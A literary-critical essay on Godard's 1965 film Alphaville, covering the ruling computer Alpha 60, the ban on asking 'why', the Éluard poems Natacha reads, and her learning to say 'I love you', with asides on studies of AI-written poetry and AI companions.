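# Poetry and love against machine logic in Godard's Alphaville

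## The film and the computer that rules its city

Jean-Luc Godard, one of the leading directors of the French New Wave, wrote and directed *Alphaville* (1965), a black-and-white film about a city run by a computer. It combines science fiction with the hard-boiled detective story. Godard filmed in and around Paris, mostly at night, instead of building futuristic sets, and used new glass-and-concrete office blocks for the city's interiors. The film opened in France on 5 May 1965 and won the Golden Bear, the top prize at the Berlin film festival, the same year.

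French audiences already knew the hero, Lemmy Caution, a trench-coated agent whom the American actor Eddie Constantine had played in a long run of cheap thrillers and plays again here. Caution drives into Alphaville from the Outlands, the name for everywhere outside the city, with the papers of a journalist called Ivan Johnson. He has come to find a missing agent, Henri Dickson, to capture or kill Professor von Braun, and to destroy Alpha 60, the ruling computer that von Braun invented. The professor's daughter Natacha (Anna Karina) serves as his official escort. Caution finds Dickson, now old, in a squalid hotel, where he dies in the arms of one of the city's licensed "seductresses". Dickson's last words begin with *conscience*, which in French means both moral conscience and consciousness, and continue with "make Alpha 60 destroy itself", "tenderness" and "save those who weep". A book of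 poems by Paul Éluard lies under his pillow. Caution falls in love with Natacha, and in his last interrogation he sets Alpha 60 a riddle. He shoots von Braun and drives away with Natacha while the inhabitants stagger along the corridors. The film ends as she says "Je vous aime".

Silverman and Farocki (1998), in *Speaking about Godard*, find Dickson's dying words baffling because they mix politics with feeling. He gives an order to sabotage a machine and makes a plea for people who cry. The two do seem unrelated until it is clear why the machine opposes crying.

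### "Because", never "why"

On the road in, Caution passes a sign that reads "silence, logic, safety, prudence". The important word is "logic", which nobody in Alphaville uses in the philosopher's sense of the rules by which a conclusion follows from its premises. The chief engineer comes nearest to defining it when he shows Caution round the computer centre. Gómez Muller (2020) transcribes the exchange in *Alphaville o la poesía insurrecta*. The engineer explains that Alpha 60 calculates and foresees the consequences that Alphaville will afterwards obey. When Caution asks why, the engineer tells him that one must never say "why", only "because". In the lives of individuals, as in the lives of nations, everything is linked and everything is consequence. Caution replies that this can't be so, since he is a free man. The engineer swallows a tranquilliser and says that this answer has no meaning.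 The staff know nothing about Caution; they record what he says, calculate and draw conclusions.

Gómez Muller calls this determinism about human beings. It treats every act as the effect of physical, biological or social causes, and hence as something an administrator can predict and manage. That is right, but determinism alone would not produce a city like this, because believing that acts have causes does not require punishing people who defy a prediction. The key word in the engineer's speech is "obey". Alpha 60 predicts what people will do, and they must then do it. Its forecasts are hard to falsify because departing from one is an offence.

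The ban on "why" protects the way the city is run. Asking why the city does something might reveal a bad reason, while "because" gives only the preceding cause. An essay in Bright Lights Film Journal argues that the rule shields the city's technical elite from challenge. To show how well the rule works, it cites a scene in which Caution asks Natacha why people in Alphaville look so sad, and she replies that it is because they lack electricity.

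She tells Caution in the car that life has only the present, and that nobody has lived in the past or will live in the future. She learned this from Alpha 60, which lectures to rows of people sitting in the dark at the Institute of General Semantics. It tells them that the present is the form of all life and that time is a circle that turns without end. Silverman and Farocki suggest that this creed fits with the government's constant planning because the city plans the future to keep it under the control of the present. If the future contains only what today's data imply, nothing new can happen in it, so it is hardly a future. The past is a problem for the city because people who remember something different can compare it with the present. Gómez Muller notes that the authorities diagnose in Caution a tendency to dwell on the past, and that he thinks more about the past than the future. Officials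 also keep removing words from the dictionary found in every hotel room, which the inhabitants call the Bible, so people have fewer and fewer words with which to make comparisons.

Alpha 60 gives its own account of this while Natacha and Caution drive to a gala. It says that neither the capitalist nor the communist world has any wicked wish to subject people to indoctrination or money, only the natural ambition of every organisation to plan all its actions. Natacha finishes the thought as they go in: "In other words, we minimize the unknown." Her line is the film's briefest statement of what the inhabitants mean by logic.

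The gala is a mass execution at an indoor swimming pool. Condemned men walk one at a time along the diving board. Gunmen shoot them, women dive in and finish them with knives, and the invited guests applaud. The men's crime is illogical behaviour. One of them wept when his wife died. Before he dies, another tells the guests that the essence of man is love and faith, courage, tenderness, generosity and sacrifice. Shortly afterwards bodyguards beat Caution up, and Natacha's eyes fill with tears. When a bystander asks whether she is crying, she says, "No, because it is not allowed."

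Weeping for a dead wife is not illogical in the ordinary sense, since it involves no contradiction and its cause is obvious. By the city's own principle that everything is consequence, the man's tears were a consequence too. But they served no purpose that Alpha 60 had set, and they tied him to someone who, on the official view of time, does not exist. Calling him illogical therefore means only that his behaviour did not fit the computer's calculation. This is the film's strongest argument about its computer, and it works because Godard picks so mild an offence. A widower's tears threaten only a government that needs to predict how its citizens will behave, whereas a rebel with a bomb would threaten any government.

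The pool is one of several ways the city gets rid of people. Dickson explains that it encourages misfits to kill themselves, and his landlord is already pressing him to do so. Caution also passes a theatre where the authorities electrocute spectators in their seats during the show, then tip them into large rubbish bins to make room for the next audience. Those who look salvageable go to a hospital for long illnesses. Its French initials, HLM, are also those of France's subsidised housing blocks, and Godard makes the pun explicit by showing one of the blocks. Alpha 60 tells Caution that ordinary men are unworthy of their position in the world and that it must therefore destroy them, then immediately explains that this means transforming them.

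Critics disagree about whether a logical society would kill people the way Alphaville does. Watkin, in *Michel Serres and film 4*, objects that the pool scene is needlessly showy and aesthetic for a culture that has supposedly given up everything except efficiency. Gómez Muller instead sees the industrial disposal of dissidents, with echoes of Auschwitz. The theatre with the bins supports his reading, but the pool supports Watkin's, since a planner who wanted only to remove unpredictable people would not need swimmers. The pool ceremony does make sense as a way of governing, though. Bright Lights Film Journal draws on Michel Foucault's history of punishment to argue that Alphaville combines the modern state's quiet surveillance with the old public execution, which showed everyone who ruled. This explains the scene but weakens the city's claim to be purely logical, because the killings are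 staged to impress the guests.

### The machine and its voice

Alpha 60 was modeled on the Gamma 60, a large computer that the French firm Machines Bull announced in 1958 as a rival to American imports and first shipped in 1960. According to Utterson's *Tarzan vs. IBM* (2008), which Watkin quotes at length, Bull made twenty. The customers included the national railways and Électricité de France, the electricity company whose headquarters appear in the film as the core of the computer complex. Godard gave Alpha 60 jobs like those that French managers had bought the Gamma 60 to do, including train and plane timetables and the supply of electric power, and added the logistics of war.

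The critic Richard Brody, in a piece reprinted in Sabzian's *Alphaville, une étrange aventure de Lemmy Caution*, traces the film's subject to a conversation at the 1964 Venice festival, where the Italian director Michelangelo Antonioni suggested computers to Godard. Godard then visited computer firms in New York and France, but the film shows little of the engineering he saw there. Silverman and Farocki identify the object that represents Alpha 60 in the lecture hall as the cooling fan of a Peugeot or a Renault with light bulbs behind it. Elsewhere a ceiling lamp or an industrial heating system represents the computer.

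Most people remember Alpha 60 for its voice, which is slow, hoarse, broken into gulps and plainly human. Godard used a man who had lost his normal speech rather than a synthesiser, and accounts differ on how the man lost it. According to Silverman and Farocki, the war had destroyed his vocal cords and he had learned to speak again from the diaphragm. They cite the critic Richard Roud, who held that Godard wanted a voice that had been, "so to speak, killed" rather than a mechanical one. In the other account, the man had cancer of the larynx and used a mechanical voice box. A device would then have produced part of the sound, which somewhat weakens Roud's contrast. In both accounts the ruler of Alphaville speaks with the voice of an injured man, which makes it hard to hear Alpha 60 as simply the opposite of a person.

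Alpha 60's lines make it harder still to see the computer as purely logical. It opens the film by saying that reality is sometimes too complex for oral communication, and that legend gives it a form in which it can spread through the world. A machine concerned only with cause and effect would have no use for legend. In its lecture, it announces that everything has been said, then adds a worried condition, provided that words do not change their meanings, and meanings their words. Godard took its speeches partly from the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. Silverman and Farocki rightly conclude that the computer represents Alphaville's ideology less faithfully than many of the city's human inhabitants do. The chief engineer, for example, never wavers, while Alpha 60 does so from its first sentence.

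### What Godard said he was doing

In a 1965 television interview quoted by Gómez Muller, Godard said that for him the film was not fiction at all. He described Alphaville as a city ruled by science and electronics, where people no longer lived but barely existed, like ants. He applied this to his audience rather than presenting it as a prediction, saying that "we" live only if we know how to see this. In the film, Dickson also mentions ants. He calls Alphaville a technical society, like that of termites and ants, which has lost its artists, novelists, musicians and painters.

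Watkin takes two further remarks by Godard from Chris Darke's book on the film. In the first, Godard said that H. G. Wells had imagined society in the future, whereas his own film brought a man from twenty years earlier into the present. This explains Caution's trench coat and old-fashioned camera. He is a relic of that earlier time, and he cannot believe the Paris of 1965. The second remark was about the *grands ensembles*, the huge housing estates then going up around French cities. Godard said that such places were meant to replace adventure with planning, and that an artist's duty was "to set traps for the planners". His complaint is about town planning and would apply even if computers did not exist.

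The working title, *Tarzan versus IBM*, suggests something cruder, a wild man against an office-machine company, and some early viewers thought the finished film was no subtler. In October 1965 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books described its message, that man is becoming "the slave of probability", as a Sunday supplement sermon. He also enjoyed the absurdity of a hero who shoots people and talks about conscience. Watkin makes a related point more seriously, noting that Caution relies on cars and guns, and kills Alpha 60's guards just after Alpha 60 has condemned him to death. This would be a serious problem if the film set humanity against technology, or gentleness against force. It is a smaller problem if the film opposes planning, since Caution's violence is at least hard to plan for.

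Two scientists were kinder to the film. On 6 May 1965, the day after it opened, the weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* gave them a double page under the headline "The robots are already here". *The Government is a Computer* (Jones, 2014) identifies them as a mathematician, Professor Kauffman, and a computer developer, Dr Jacques Sauvan. They recognised the Gamma 60 and agreed that the split between technocrats and people was accurate. They also agreed that language was growing poorer and syntax simpler, which they connected with the "robotization" of humanity. As an example, Kauffman said that technocrats had turned the voter into a consumer and now placed a government in power as they would place a washing powder in a supermarket, "by calculating demand".

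Two men's reactions to a film in a magazine, with no measurements of anyone's syntax, are weak evidence about computers. They are better evidence of how informed people in 1965 understood the threat. One of the men built computers for a living, and both blamed the technocrats after seeing a film about a tyrannical computer.

### How wide the target is

Some critics take the film to be attacking thought itself. Lamb, in *Notes on… Alphaville*, quotes John Thomas of *Film Quarterly*, who says Godard is attacking the way people now weigh up their lives by intellect, "at the expense of feeling". Silverman and Farocki write at one point that for Godard reason is the illness and love the cure. Gómez Muller sees a narrower target, specifying in a footnote that Alphaville is ruled by instrumental rationality, the kind that finds efficient means to a given end, rather than by rationality in general.

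The scenes favour the tighter reading. Alphaville punishes people for asking why, the most basic act of reasoning, and the film's hero is the person who keeps asking. Caution is a detective who takes notes, compares what people tell him and draws inferences, and the film never suggests that he should stop. Thomas is right that the city crushes feeling, but it also crushes curiosity, and Alpha 60 cannot schedule tears or questions. Reading the film as a simple contest between head and heart leaves out the attack on curiosity.

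Godard opposes calculation used to remove the unforeseen from human life, rather than reason, science or machinery in general. In their last interview, Alpha 60 tells Caution that it will calculate "so that failure is impossible", and Caution answers that he will fight so that failure is possible.

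## Paul Éluard's poems in the film

Paul Éluard (1895–1952) helped found surrealism, a movement of writers and painters who gathered round André Breton in Paris in the 1920s and trusted dreams, chance and unplanned association more than reasoned composition. He was its chief love poet, and during the German occupation he also wrote for the Resistance. He published *Capitale de la douleur* (*Capital of Pain*) in 1926, while he was a full member of the group, and dedicated one of its four parts to Breton. The critic Chris Darke, in a passage that Watkin quotes, calls everything surrealism stood for "irreducibly hostile" to a technocratic society. In the film, Caution finds the book under Dickson's pillow in Alphaville, which his voice-over calls the capital of its galaxy. Godard may have liked the title simply because a *capitale* is a capital city.

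Natacha first reads from the book about half an hour later. In the meantime, Alpha 60 interrogates Caution and asks him what turns night into light. He answers, "Poetry." His answer is only a slogan at that point, because the film has not yet shown poetry doing this.

### A message in code

As a secret agent, Caution assumes the book holds a message, because it belonged to a dead colleague and someone has underlined passages in it. He hands it to Natacha in his hotel room and has her read. She first reads that we live forgetting our own metamorphoses and that an echo runs all through the day, along with a question about whether we are near to our *conscience* or far from it, a word she does not know. Caution says short phrases to her in quick succession and asks if she has ever heard of secret messages. She replies that she has heard of secrets: planning secrets, the atomic secret, the secret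 of memory.

Most of the verse she speaks does not come from the book in her hands, though a viewer would naturally assume it does. Gómez Muller traced her first lines to a book that Éluard published twenty years later. He traced the recital, the sequence in which her voice answers her own question about what love is, to that book and two others. The phrases in between come from the book she is holding, which was published in 1926.

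| Words in the film | Speaker | Where Éluard published them |
|---|---|---|
| The lines on metamorphoses, the echo and *conscience* | Natacha | *Le dur désir de durer* (1946) |
| "Death in conversation" | Caution | *Capitale de la douleur*, title of a poem in the first part |
| "Your eyes have returned from an arbitrary country", and the next line | Natacha | *Capitale de la douleur*, opening of "L'égalité des sexes" |
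| "Dying of not dying" | Caution | *Capitale de la douleur*, title of the second part |
| "To get caught in the trap" | Caution | *Capitale de la douleur*, title of a prose poem in the second part |
| "Men who change" | Caution | *Capitale de la douleur*, a poem in the third part |
| The recital | Natacha | *Le dur désir de durer* (1946), *Corps mémorable* (1948) and *Le Phénix* (1951) |

Éluard wrote all the lines that the film presents as coming from the book, so some accounts are wrong to call them "faux quotations". Five of the items above are in the 1926 book. For the others, only the attribution is false, since Natacha appears to read verse from 1946 in a 1926 volume.

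Godard had quoted loosely for years. In *La citation littéraire dans la critique de cinéma de Jean-Luc Godard*, Fallon (2017) counted 132 authors in Godard's film reviews of the 1950s, and found that he had trimmed a sentence about the Mediterranean and used it to praise a Soviet war film. In *Alphaville*, quoting loosely let him use Éluard's late poems, which are plain enough for a cinema audience to follow on one hearing. The 1926 book is harder, with lines such as "all my animals are compulsory" that would have taught Natacha little about love.

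The couplet about the arbitrary country suits her better than anything else in the scene. It describes a place where nobody ever knew what a look is, and she says it reminds her of something but can't think what. The rest of the poem, which the film leaves out, is rougher. Its speaker addresses a statue with a closed head, felled by his love and his "savage's tricks", and carries her off without a fight. This closely fits a film with the working title *Tarzan versus IBM*, though it doesn't flatter Caution. The prose poem about the trap also resembles the conversation in the hotel room. A traveller in a restaurant keeps pressing the speaker, who replies that he knows no mystery and doesn't even know what the word means. We can't tell whether Godard expected anyone to remember the rest of either poem.

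Silverman and Farocki argue that the book contains the key to destroying Alphaville, but that Caution is looking for the wrong sort of key. On their interpretation, the echo is the voice of Alpha 60, which goes on talking inside every inhabitant's head, and the metamorphosis is the change that has made people lose consciousness of themselves, which someone has to reverse. They say that only someone who reads the book "poetically", as Natacha does when she broods over a word she cannot understand, will discover its secret. The message Dickson meant to pass on is love.

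Their account of the echo is weak. It depends on reading the line as an echo beyond anguish and caresses, but the line can equally mean an echo *of* anguish or of a caress, which nobody would hear from Alpha 60. The account also treats the line as a code, giving each noun a hidden meaning. But the general point still holds. A coded message has one correct solution, which anyone with the key can reach without feeling anything, so if Dickson had left a cipher, Alpha 60 would have solved it better than anyone else in the city.

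### The recital

Natacha asks what it means to be in love, and then what love is. After each question Godard cuts to a police car, and the second time policemen are getting out of it. She then begins her recital in voice-over, accompanied by music used only in this sequence and images of her, sometimes with Caution. The critic Adrian Martin, whom Watkin quotes from Darke's book, describes the recital as "a gigantic collage" of verses from different poems. He also notes that she read haltingly and without understanding earlier in the scene, but is now fluent.

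The first words are "your voice, your eyes, your hands, your lips", and the camera comes as close to Natacha's eye as it can. Gómez Muller matched the lines that mention light with the images on screen. The screen is black at "the light that goes", shows her face in close-up at "the light that returns", and goes black again at "from need to know". Then, as she says that she has seen the night create the day, the light on her face grows until the image is overexposed. The brightening image illustrates Caution's answer, "poetry", when Alpha 60 asks him what turns darkness into light.

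The middle of the recital has fewer images of light and is more surrealist. A caress takes us out of childhood, and the human form grows clearer, like a dialogue between lovers. The poem then turns to chance events, words spoken without thinking, drifting feelings, and men wandering round the city. Silverman and Farocki hear surrealism in this praise of chance and drift. The passage also comes close to listing what Alphaville's planners are trying to abolish.

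Natacha goes on to say that everything is in motion, and that to live one need only advance straight ahead towards all those one loves. She crosses a room lit only by the advertising signs outside and switches on a table lamp, while the word "faith" comes loose from one of the signs. She says "I was going towards you", and endlessly towards the light, as she walks round the table, so the straight path in the poem becomes a circle. She then turns the lamp off. In the last line, the rays of the loved one's arms part the mist. By then she and Caution are embracing in silhouette at the window, among reflections of the street lights.

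The first condemned man expressed one of these thoughts half an hour earlier, at the swimming pool, when he said that to create life one need only advance in a straight line towards what one loves. Natacha's explanation of love therefore includes some of his last words, whether or not she remembers them. This suggests that people in Alphaville already had poetry before Caution arrived from the Outlands.

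The film's lights also don't divide as neatly into public and personal as critics sometimes suggest. Watkin contrasts the stark public neon of Alphaville with the small personal flame of Caution's cigarette lighter, but the lamp in the recital is electric, and the signs outside are advertisements. Gómez Muller takes the lamp to mean that lovers can switch meaning on and off. The scene at least shows Natacha working the switch herself, in a city where Alpha 60 runs the power supply.

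### What Alpha 60 does with poets

Shortly before the recital, Natacha explains that some people still write incomprehensible things, which used to be called poetry. She says they live in accursed districts and end up killing themselves. Alpha 60 sometimes classifies and codes their writing, she adds, since it can always serve some purpose. The city therefore keeps its poets' work on file, even though it executes a man for his feelings. Gómez Muller calls the result poetry with the poetry removed, a set of rules for producing effects. In 1965 this was a joke about bureaucrats, but it now uncomfortably resembles how companies build language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous stores of text, including poems.

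Watkin suspects that poetry is useful to such a system in another way. He says a little Éluard might "sugar the pill" and let people feel that they are resisting technology while they quietly adapt to it. Natacha's remark about usefulness gives him some support, but people in Alphaville calm down by taking tranquillisers, not by reading verse.

The scenes with the book suggest that a computer could store, sort and reproduce all the poetry in the world without understanding any of it. On this view, understanding a love poem means letting it change you, as it changes Natacha, whereas classifying a poem doesn't change the classifier. The claim about understanding is plausible, at least for love poetry, since a reader who could label every image in the recital but had no idea why anyone would say such things to another person would not have understood it. Alpha 60's own lines cast doubt on the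 claim about classifying, because the computer that classifies poetry has begun to talk like the poets. As Gómez Muller discovered, when it lectures that everything has been said, it is speaking an altered sentence from *Clef de la poésie* (1944), a book on poetry by Jean Paulhan.

Welch-Larson (2024) argues in *People Have Become Slaves to Probability* that a computer is "only capable of recombination, not creative thought", because what has come before governs all its outputs. This describes Alpha 60's creed well enough, but it fails as a test for telling machines from poets, because it would also deny that the recital at the film's climax is creative. Godard assembled the recital from three books, and some of its lines are only the titles of poems. Fallon likens his way of quoting to the collages of the poet Louis Aragon and to the *cadavre exquis*, the surrealist game in which each player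 adds to a sentence or drawing without seeing what the others have put.

The surrealists would not have minded the comparison with machinery. Watkin describes a photomontage titled "automatic writing", in which Breton stands at a microscope, and cites scholars who connect the movement with scientific recording instruments. The recital celebrates words said without thinking, which is odd in a film against a computer, since people accuse computers of producing words without thinking.

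A better defence of the recital starts from the fact that Godard chose the lines. In a 1962 interview that Fallon quotes, he said that people in life quote what pleases them, and that if you want to say something, the only solution is to say it. On this view, even a collage of borrowed words can be a declaration of love if someone means them, and originality alone does not make a sentence a declaration. This argument is much more persuasive than the appeal to originality, but if it is right, readers can no longer tell from the page alone whether there was a poet behind the words.

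### Who wrote this stanza?

Two recent experiments bear that out. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) took sixteen published Czech poems, cut each at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 Preview, an OpenAI language model, to add a stanza. They neither edited its output nor picked the best results. Each of 126 Czech speakers, mostly young and few of them experts, then judged sixteen stanzas, some by the model and some by the original poets, without seeing both versions of any stanza. They identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and only 40.2% of the time for contemporary poems.

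The readers also liked the model's stanzas more, by 2.0 to 1.4 on a five-step scale starting at zero. Yet stanzas they believed a machine had written scored 1.0, against 2.3 for those they took to be human. The experiment can't show whether readers liked a stanza less because they suspected a machine had written it, or suspected this because they disliked it. Its design may also have favoured the model, because a stanza cut from the middle of someone's poem can be puzzling by itself. In one of the originals, which is in free verse, two old acquaintances meet among luminous jellyfish near a war memorial. The model continued it in rhyme, with the sort of romantic cliché in which time stops when eyes meet.

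In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) gave GPT-4 more help, putting it through something like a poetry workshop in Hebrew for seven months, with exercises, criticism and revision. The model never mastered strict rhyme and metre, but it acquired a recognisable style and a pen name, Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher later published a collection of its poems. After the workshop but before the book appeared, fifty humanities students and graduates each read six poems, three by the model and three by established poets. They labelled the poets' work human 54% of the time and the model's 52%. Tohar and colleagues caution that this does not make the poems equal in literary value.

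These results refute the idea that readers can always recognize a machine's verse. They have little bearing on the film's argument, which is about how a poem affects its reader. Both experiments tested computers as writers, while Alphaville's computer is supposed to fail as a reader. Neither team asked whether a poem had changed any of its human readers. If one had, it might have found that a machine's stanza can affect someone as Éluard's lines affect Natacha, and nothing in the film rules that out.

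In Naomi Efron's poem "My Name in a Voice Not Mine", the speaker says "I" for the first time and hears someone else. The speaker says that nothing seemed its own "when read inside lines I had not written". Tohar and colleagues think that this kind of self-reference narrows the difference between humans and machines. Saying "I" is weak evidence for that, since a program that has learned from poets will say it because poets do. But Natacha also speaks of her love in lines she did not write, and audiences believe her. Their reasons must come from outside the verse, from what she remembers and what she does next.

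## How Natacha learns to say "I love you"

Natacha first meets Caution at the door of his hotel room, and Godard shows the start of their conversation twice. The first time, she gives her name, Caution says he knows it, and she asks, "How do you know?" The second time, with both of them in the shot, Caution says "Miss von Braun?" and she replies, "Yes. I'm very well, thank you, you're welcome." People all over the city use this greeting, and Bright Lights Film Journal's *Technocratic Totalitarianism* points out that Caution never asks any of them how they are. Watkin gives the French as "je vais très bien merci je vous en prie". The greeting covers both sides of an exchange of courtesies, so the other person has nothing left to say.

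A May 1966 review, reprinted in BFI's *Big Screen Classics* (2025), calls Natacha "a robot restored to humanity by Lemmy's love". The first version of the meeting already counts against this description, because "How do you know?" is a real question. Silverman and Farocki also notice that people in Alphaville nod when they say no and shake their heads when they say yes. They think Natacha is resisting her own words when she does this.

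On the way to the lift, Caution asks Natacha whether anyone has ever fallen in love with her. She asks what that means. He assumes she is making a fool of him, and they walk on in silence.

After the executions at the pool, tears run down Natacha's face while she denies that she is crying. Godard turns off the lights around her so that her face stands out. Her denial follows the city's reasoning that she can't be crying because crying is forbidden. But nobody has taught her to cry, and Caution, who has just been beaten, is in no state to teach her.

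### The missing words

Back in the hotel room, Natacha stumbles over "conscience" in the book of poems and looks for the Bible, which is the hotel's dictionary. The word isn't in it, and she concludes that nobody in the city knows what it means any more. In Gómez Muller's transcription, she then explains that words disappear from the dictionary almost every day because they are accursed, and that officials sometimes add new ones to match new truths. In the last two or three months she has lost several that she liked very much: "robin redbreast", "to weep", "autumn light" and "tenderness". Watkin mentions that the city has buttons for winter and summer but none for the seasons between, which may be why "autumn light" was removed.

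English versions of the film translate her missing word as "conscience". Silverman and Farocki think this is a mistake and that Godard "clearly means" consciousness. One of Caution's answers to Alpha 60 supports them. When the computer asks about his religion, he borrows the title of a book by the philosopher Henri Bergson, *Essai sur les données immédiates de la conscience* (1889), which distinguishes time as people live it from the time of science. Bergson's *conscience* is consciousness. In the English that Bright Lights Film Journal quotes, Caution believes in "the inspirations of conscience", which sounds like a remark about morals. (Gómez Muller has him say that he does *not* believe in Bergson's data, but as an answer about religion a profession of belief makes more sense.)

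Natacha is conscious in the ordinary sense, since she sees, answers and asks questions from her first scene. But she has trouble noticing her own state, as her tears show, and she doesn't judge what goes on around her. At the pool, according to Sketches of Time's *Swimmers About to Dive*, she recognises one of the condemned men and remarks, "Say, I know him. He wept when his wife died." She mentions his grief as if it were any other fact about him. She needs *conscience* in both senses, awareness to see that she is crying and moral judgement to see that the killing is wrong, so both translations are half right.

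The theory behind the dictionary is that people can think only in the vocabulary they have, as Bright Lights Film Journal puts it. If officials delete "tenderness", people will stop talking about tenderness, then stop noticing it, and eventually lose tenderness itself. George Orwell based Newspeak, the official language in his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), on much the same idea.

Natacha is the best evidence in the film against this theory. "To weep" is on her list of lost words, yet she used the verb correctly at the pool about twenty-five minutes earlier, and she has wept herself. She also misses tenderness, which she could hardly do if the idea had disappeared when the word was removed from the dictionary.

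A defender of the theory could reply that two or three months is too short a time. Officials presumably removed "love" and "conscience" much earlier, and she doesn't know those words. A child who grew up with next year's edition would never have known tenderness and so couldn't miss it. This reply is fair, but it changes the theory from one about what individuals can think to one about what they can pass on. It also works better for some words than for others. People without the word "robin" would still see a small bird with a red breast. Love is more vulnerable, because being in love is partly a matter of taking one's own feelings to be love. Someone without the idea might attribute the same feelings to illness or a lack of electricity.

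Silverman and Farocki's comparison with Freud fits Natacha better. In psychoanalysis, a person who can't put something into words can't recall it either, but it is still there, and speech can bring it back. In Alphaville the repression comes from society. On this account Natacha's feelings survive, but the censors have made it hard for her to recognise them or to find out whether anyone else has them. While looking for the dictionary, she tells Caution she is beginning to be frightened, because when he is there she no longer understands what is happening. Gómez Muller observes that this is the film's only daylight scene, and that the sun falls on her just as she says nobody knows what *conscience* means.

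### Love and sensuality

Natacha thinks that she was born in Alphaville. Over breakfast Caution questions her about it, pouring whiskey into his cup and, as Silverman and Farocki say, playing the psychoanalyst. Eventually she says "Nuevo York" and remembers Broadway in winter, sparkling under snow "as soft and gentle as mink". In Alphaville, winter comes at the press of a button. Caution also explains how she came to the city and tells her that she doesn't belong there. For Silverman and Farocki, nobody is born in Alphaville, because it is a state of mind that people fall into after starting life elsewhere. The plot doesn't require so broad a claim, but in Natacha's case at least, it means that Caution is helping her recover something rather than bringing her a feeling from abroad.

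When Natacha asks Lemmy Caution what love is, he tries to show her with a caress. She says she knows all about that and calls it sensuality. He answers that sensuality is a result of love and cannot exist without it.

Her remark is more revealing than his. Alphaville has kept sex as a hotel service, with seductresses graded by class, so in her experience touch has never had anything to do with love, and a caress can't teach her the difference. Caution's reply is false in Alphaville, where hotels provide sensuality without love. He may mean that the seductresses don't offer true sensuality, but then he is only defining the word to suit himself.

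A weaker version of his claim holds up. The same embrace can be different things, depending on what the people in it make of it. Dickson, who had the money from Caution, greeted his seductress as Madame Récamier, Madame de Pompadour and Madame Bovary. Silverman and Farocki call these greetings gestures of love. He could have had her company without them, so he evidently wanted more. Silverman and Farocki also stress that Natacha learns what love means through language, in the recital, after touch has failed. Her lines there mention a caress, so touch returns once she has words to go with it.

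The recital doesn't free her, however. The police arrive right after it and order her to tell story number 842, which has a punch line that never fails on anyone who can still laugh or cry. She tells it, Caution doubles up laughing, and the police seize him.

### The drive out of the city

In the car at the end, Natacha notices that Caution is looking at her strangely and waiting for her to say something. She tells him that she doesn't know what to say, that nobody taught her these words, and asks him to help. He refuses, telling her that she will be saved only if she manages it alone, and that if she can't, she is as lost as the dead of Alphaville. She says the sentence one word at a time, "Je... vous... aime", and then repeats it whole. Zissman (2017), in *Klute Your Enthusiasm (3)*, says that she stammers it. Díaz de la Vega (2018), in *Jean-Luc Godard's amour fou*, hears an effort that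 becomes a revelation.

Natacha isn't quite right that she doesn't know the words, because the recital includes "the fact that I love you", with the intimate *tu*. In the car she says *vous*, the polite form that she and Caution use with each other. She has put the verb into her own everyday speech, where even the stock greeting contains "je vous", rather than repeating Éluard.

Caution has a good reason for refusing to tell Natacha the sentence. If he did, she would say it and neither of them would know any more, because people in Alphaville say what they are told to say. Story 842 worked perfectly well on command. A declaration of love is valuable because it depends on what the speaker feels, and if Caution dictated the words, Natacha would say them whatever she felt.

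Silverman and Farocki call "I love you" the most "performative" words in the film, borrowing the philosophers' term for words that do something by being spoken, as a promise does. But many performatives still work when someone else supplies the words. A couple who repeat their marriage vows after a registrar are married because they have consented to the vows, whoever composed them. Someone who says "I love you" is also telling the hearer what they feel, and being prompted undermines that.

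Caution has been prompting her since they met. He brought up love within minutes, handed her the poems, lectured her on sensuality and told her where she came from. In the car he stares at her until she guesses that he wants a particular answer, then warns her that failing to give it is as bad as death. This is uncomfortably like an oral examination. The 1966 review in BFI says Caution "forces" her to look for the meaning of forgotten words, and Richard Brody, in Sabzian's *Alphaville*, says Caution persuades her to adopt his humanistic values.

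So his refusal at the last moment proves rather little, but it doesn't follow that she doesn't mean what she says. Everyone learns "I love you" from other people, often from parents who say it first and wait to hear it back, and children who learn it that way can come to mean it. She means the words if they now depend on her feelings. The best evidence that they do comes from before most of the lessons, when she cried over Caution even though nobody was waiting for her to and the city kills people for crying.

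Chatbots can now produce "I love you" on request, and some people have become deeply attached to them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analysed the top posts on a Reddit forum about AI companions with more than 27,000 members. Relationships often began while people were using a chatbot for something else. Some members wore wedding rings, and some grieved when a company updated the model. The posts can't show how common such attachment is, but they do show that it can grow without proof that the machine means what it says. A declaration that the user had asked for would fail Caution's test. An unprompted one is harder to judge. It would still come entirely from training on other people's words, but Natacha was coached too. Her tears set her apart because they went against everything the city had taught her, and there is no agreement on what the equivalent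 would be in a chatbot.

### A violent man and a passive woman

A plainer complaint is that a violent man wakes a passive woman and teaches her to feel, and the feeling she learns is love for him. Caution's treatment of other women strengthens the complaint. On his first evening he roughs up Beatrice, the hotel's seductress. He then has her hold a pin-up poster over her head and shoots two holes through its breasts, without putting down his Raymond Chandler novel.

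In Silverman and Farocki's book, written as a dialogue, Silverman defends Caution up to a point. She argues that he stands for whatever in people resists the technocrats' plans, whether or not it is good, and that his violence sets him apart from a tranquillised city. She sees the shooting as more sentimental than misogynistic, since he is protesting against sensuality without feeling. Before and after he fires, Godard cuts to a speeding car and a beep that often signifies censorship in the film. She infers that the city is censoring emotion rather than the gunfire. Farocki adds that the violence is in quotation marks, a prop like the trench coat.

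This explains why a film about forbidden feeling has a thug for a hero. Caution may be shooting at the poster of a woman out of strong feeling, but he is still a menace to Beatrice, who is holding it. Godard also divides up the feelings in a conventional way, giving guns to Caution and tears to Natacha.

Natacha's own part in the story is a better answer to the complaint. She asks Caution a real question when they first meet, cries unprompted and remembers words that the censors have removed. Silverman says that with the poems, Caution has to learn from Natacha, though he is the teacher. Godard described Caution as a man who brings light to people who no longer know what it is. In Second Sight Cinema's *Godard and Karina*, he instead discovers the light in her. That reading is kinder to Natacha, but it still gives her little to do.

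In the Greek myth, Orpheus leads his dead wife Eurydice out of the underworld and loses her because he looks back. In the film's final drive, Godard applies the ban on looking back to Natacha instead, and she twice begins to turn round. Unlike Eurydice, she could ruin the rescue, and she must also complete it by speaking.

Karina and Godard had divorced shortly before filming began, and he ended the film on her face as she said "I love you", a line from his script. Díaz de la Vega finds the emotion so genuine that it overcomes Godard's usual artificiality.

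## The riddle and the end of Alpha 60

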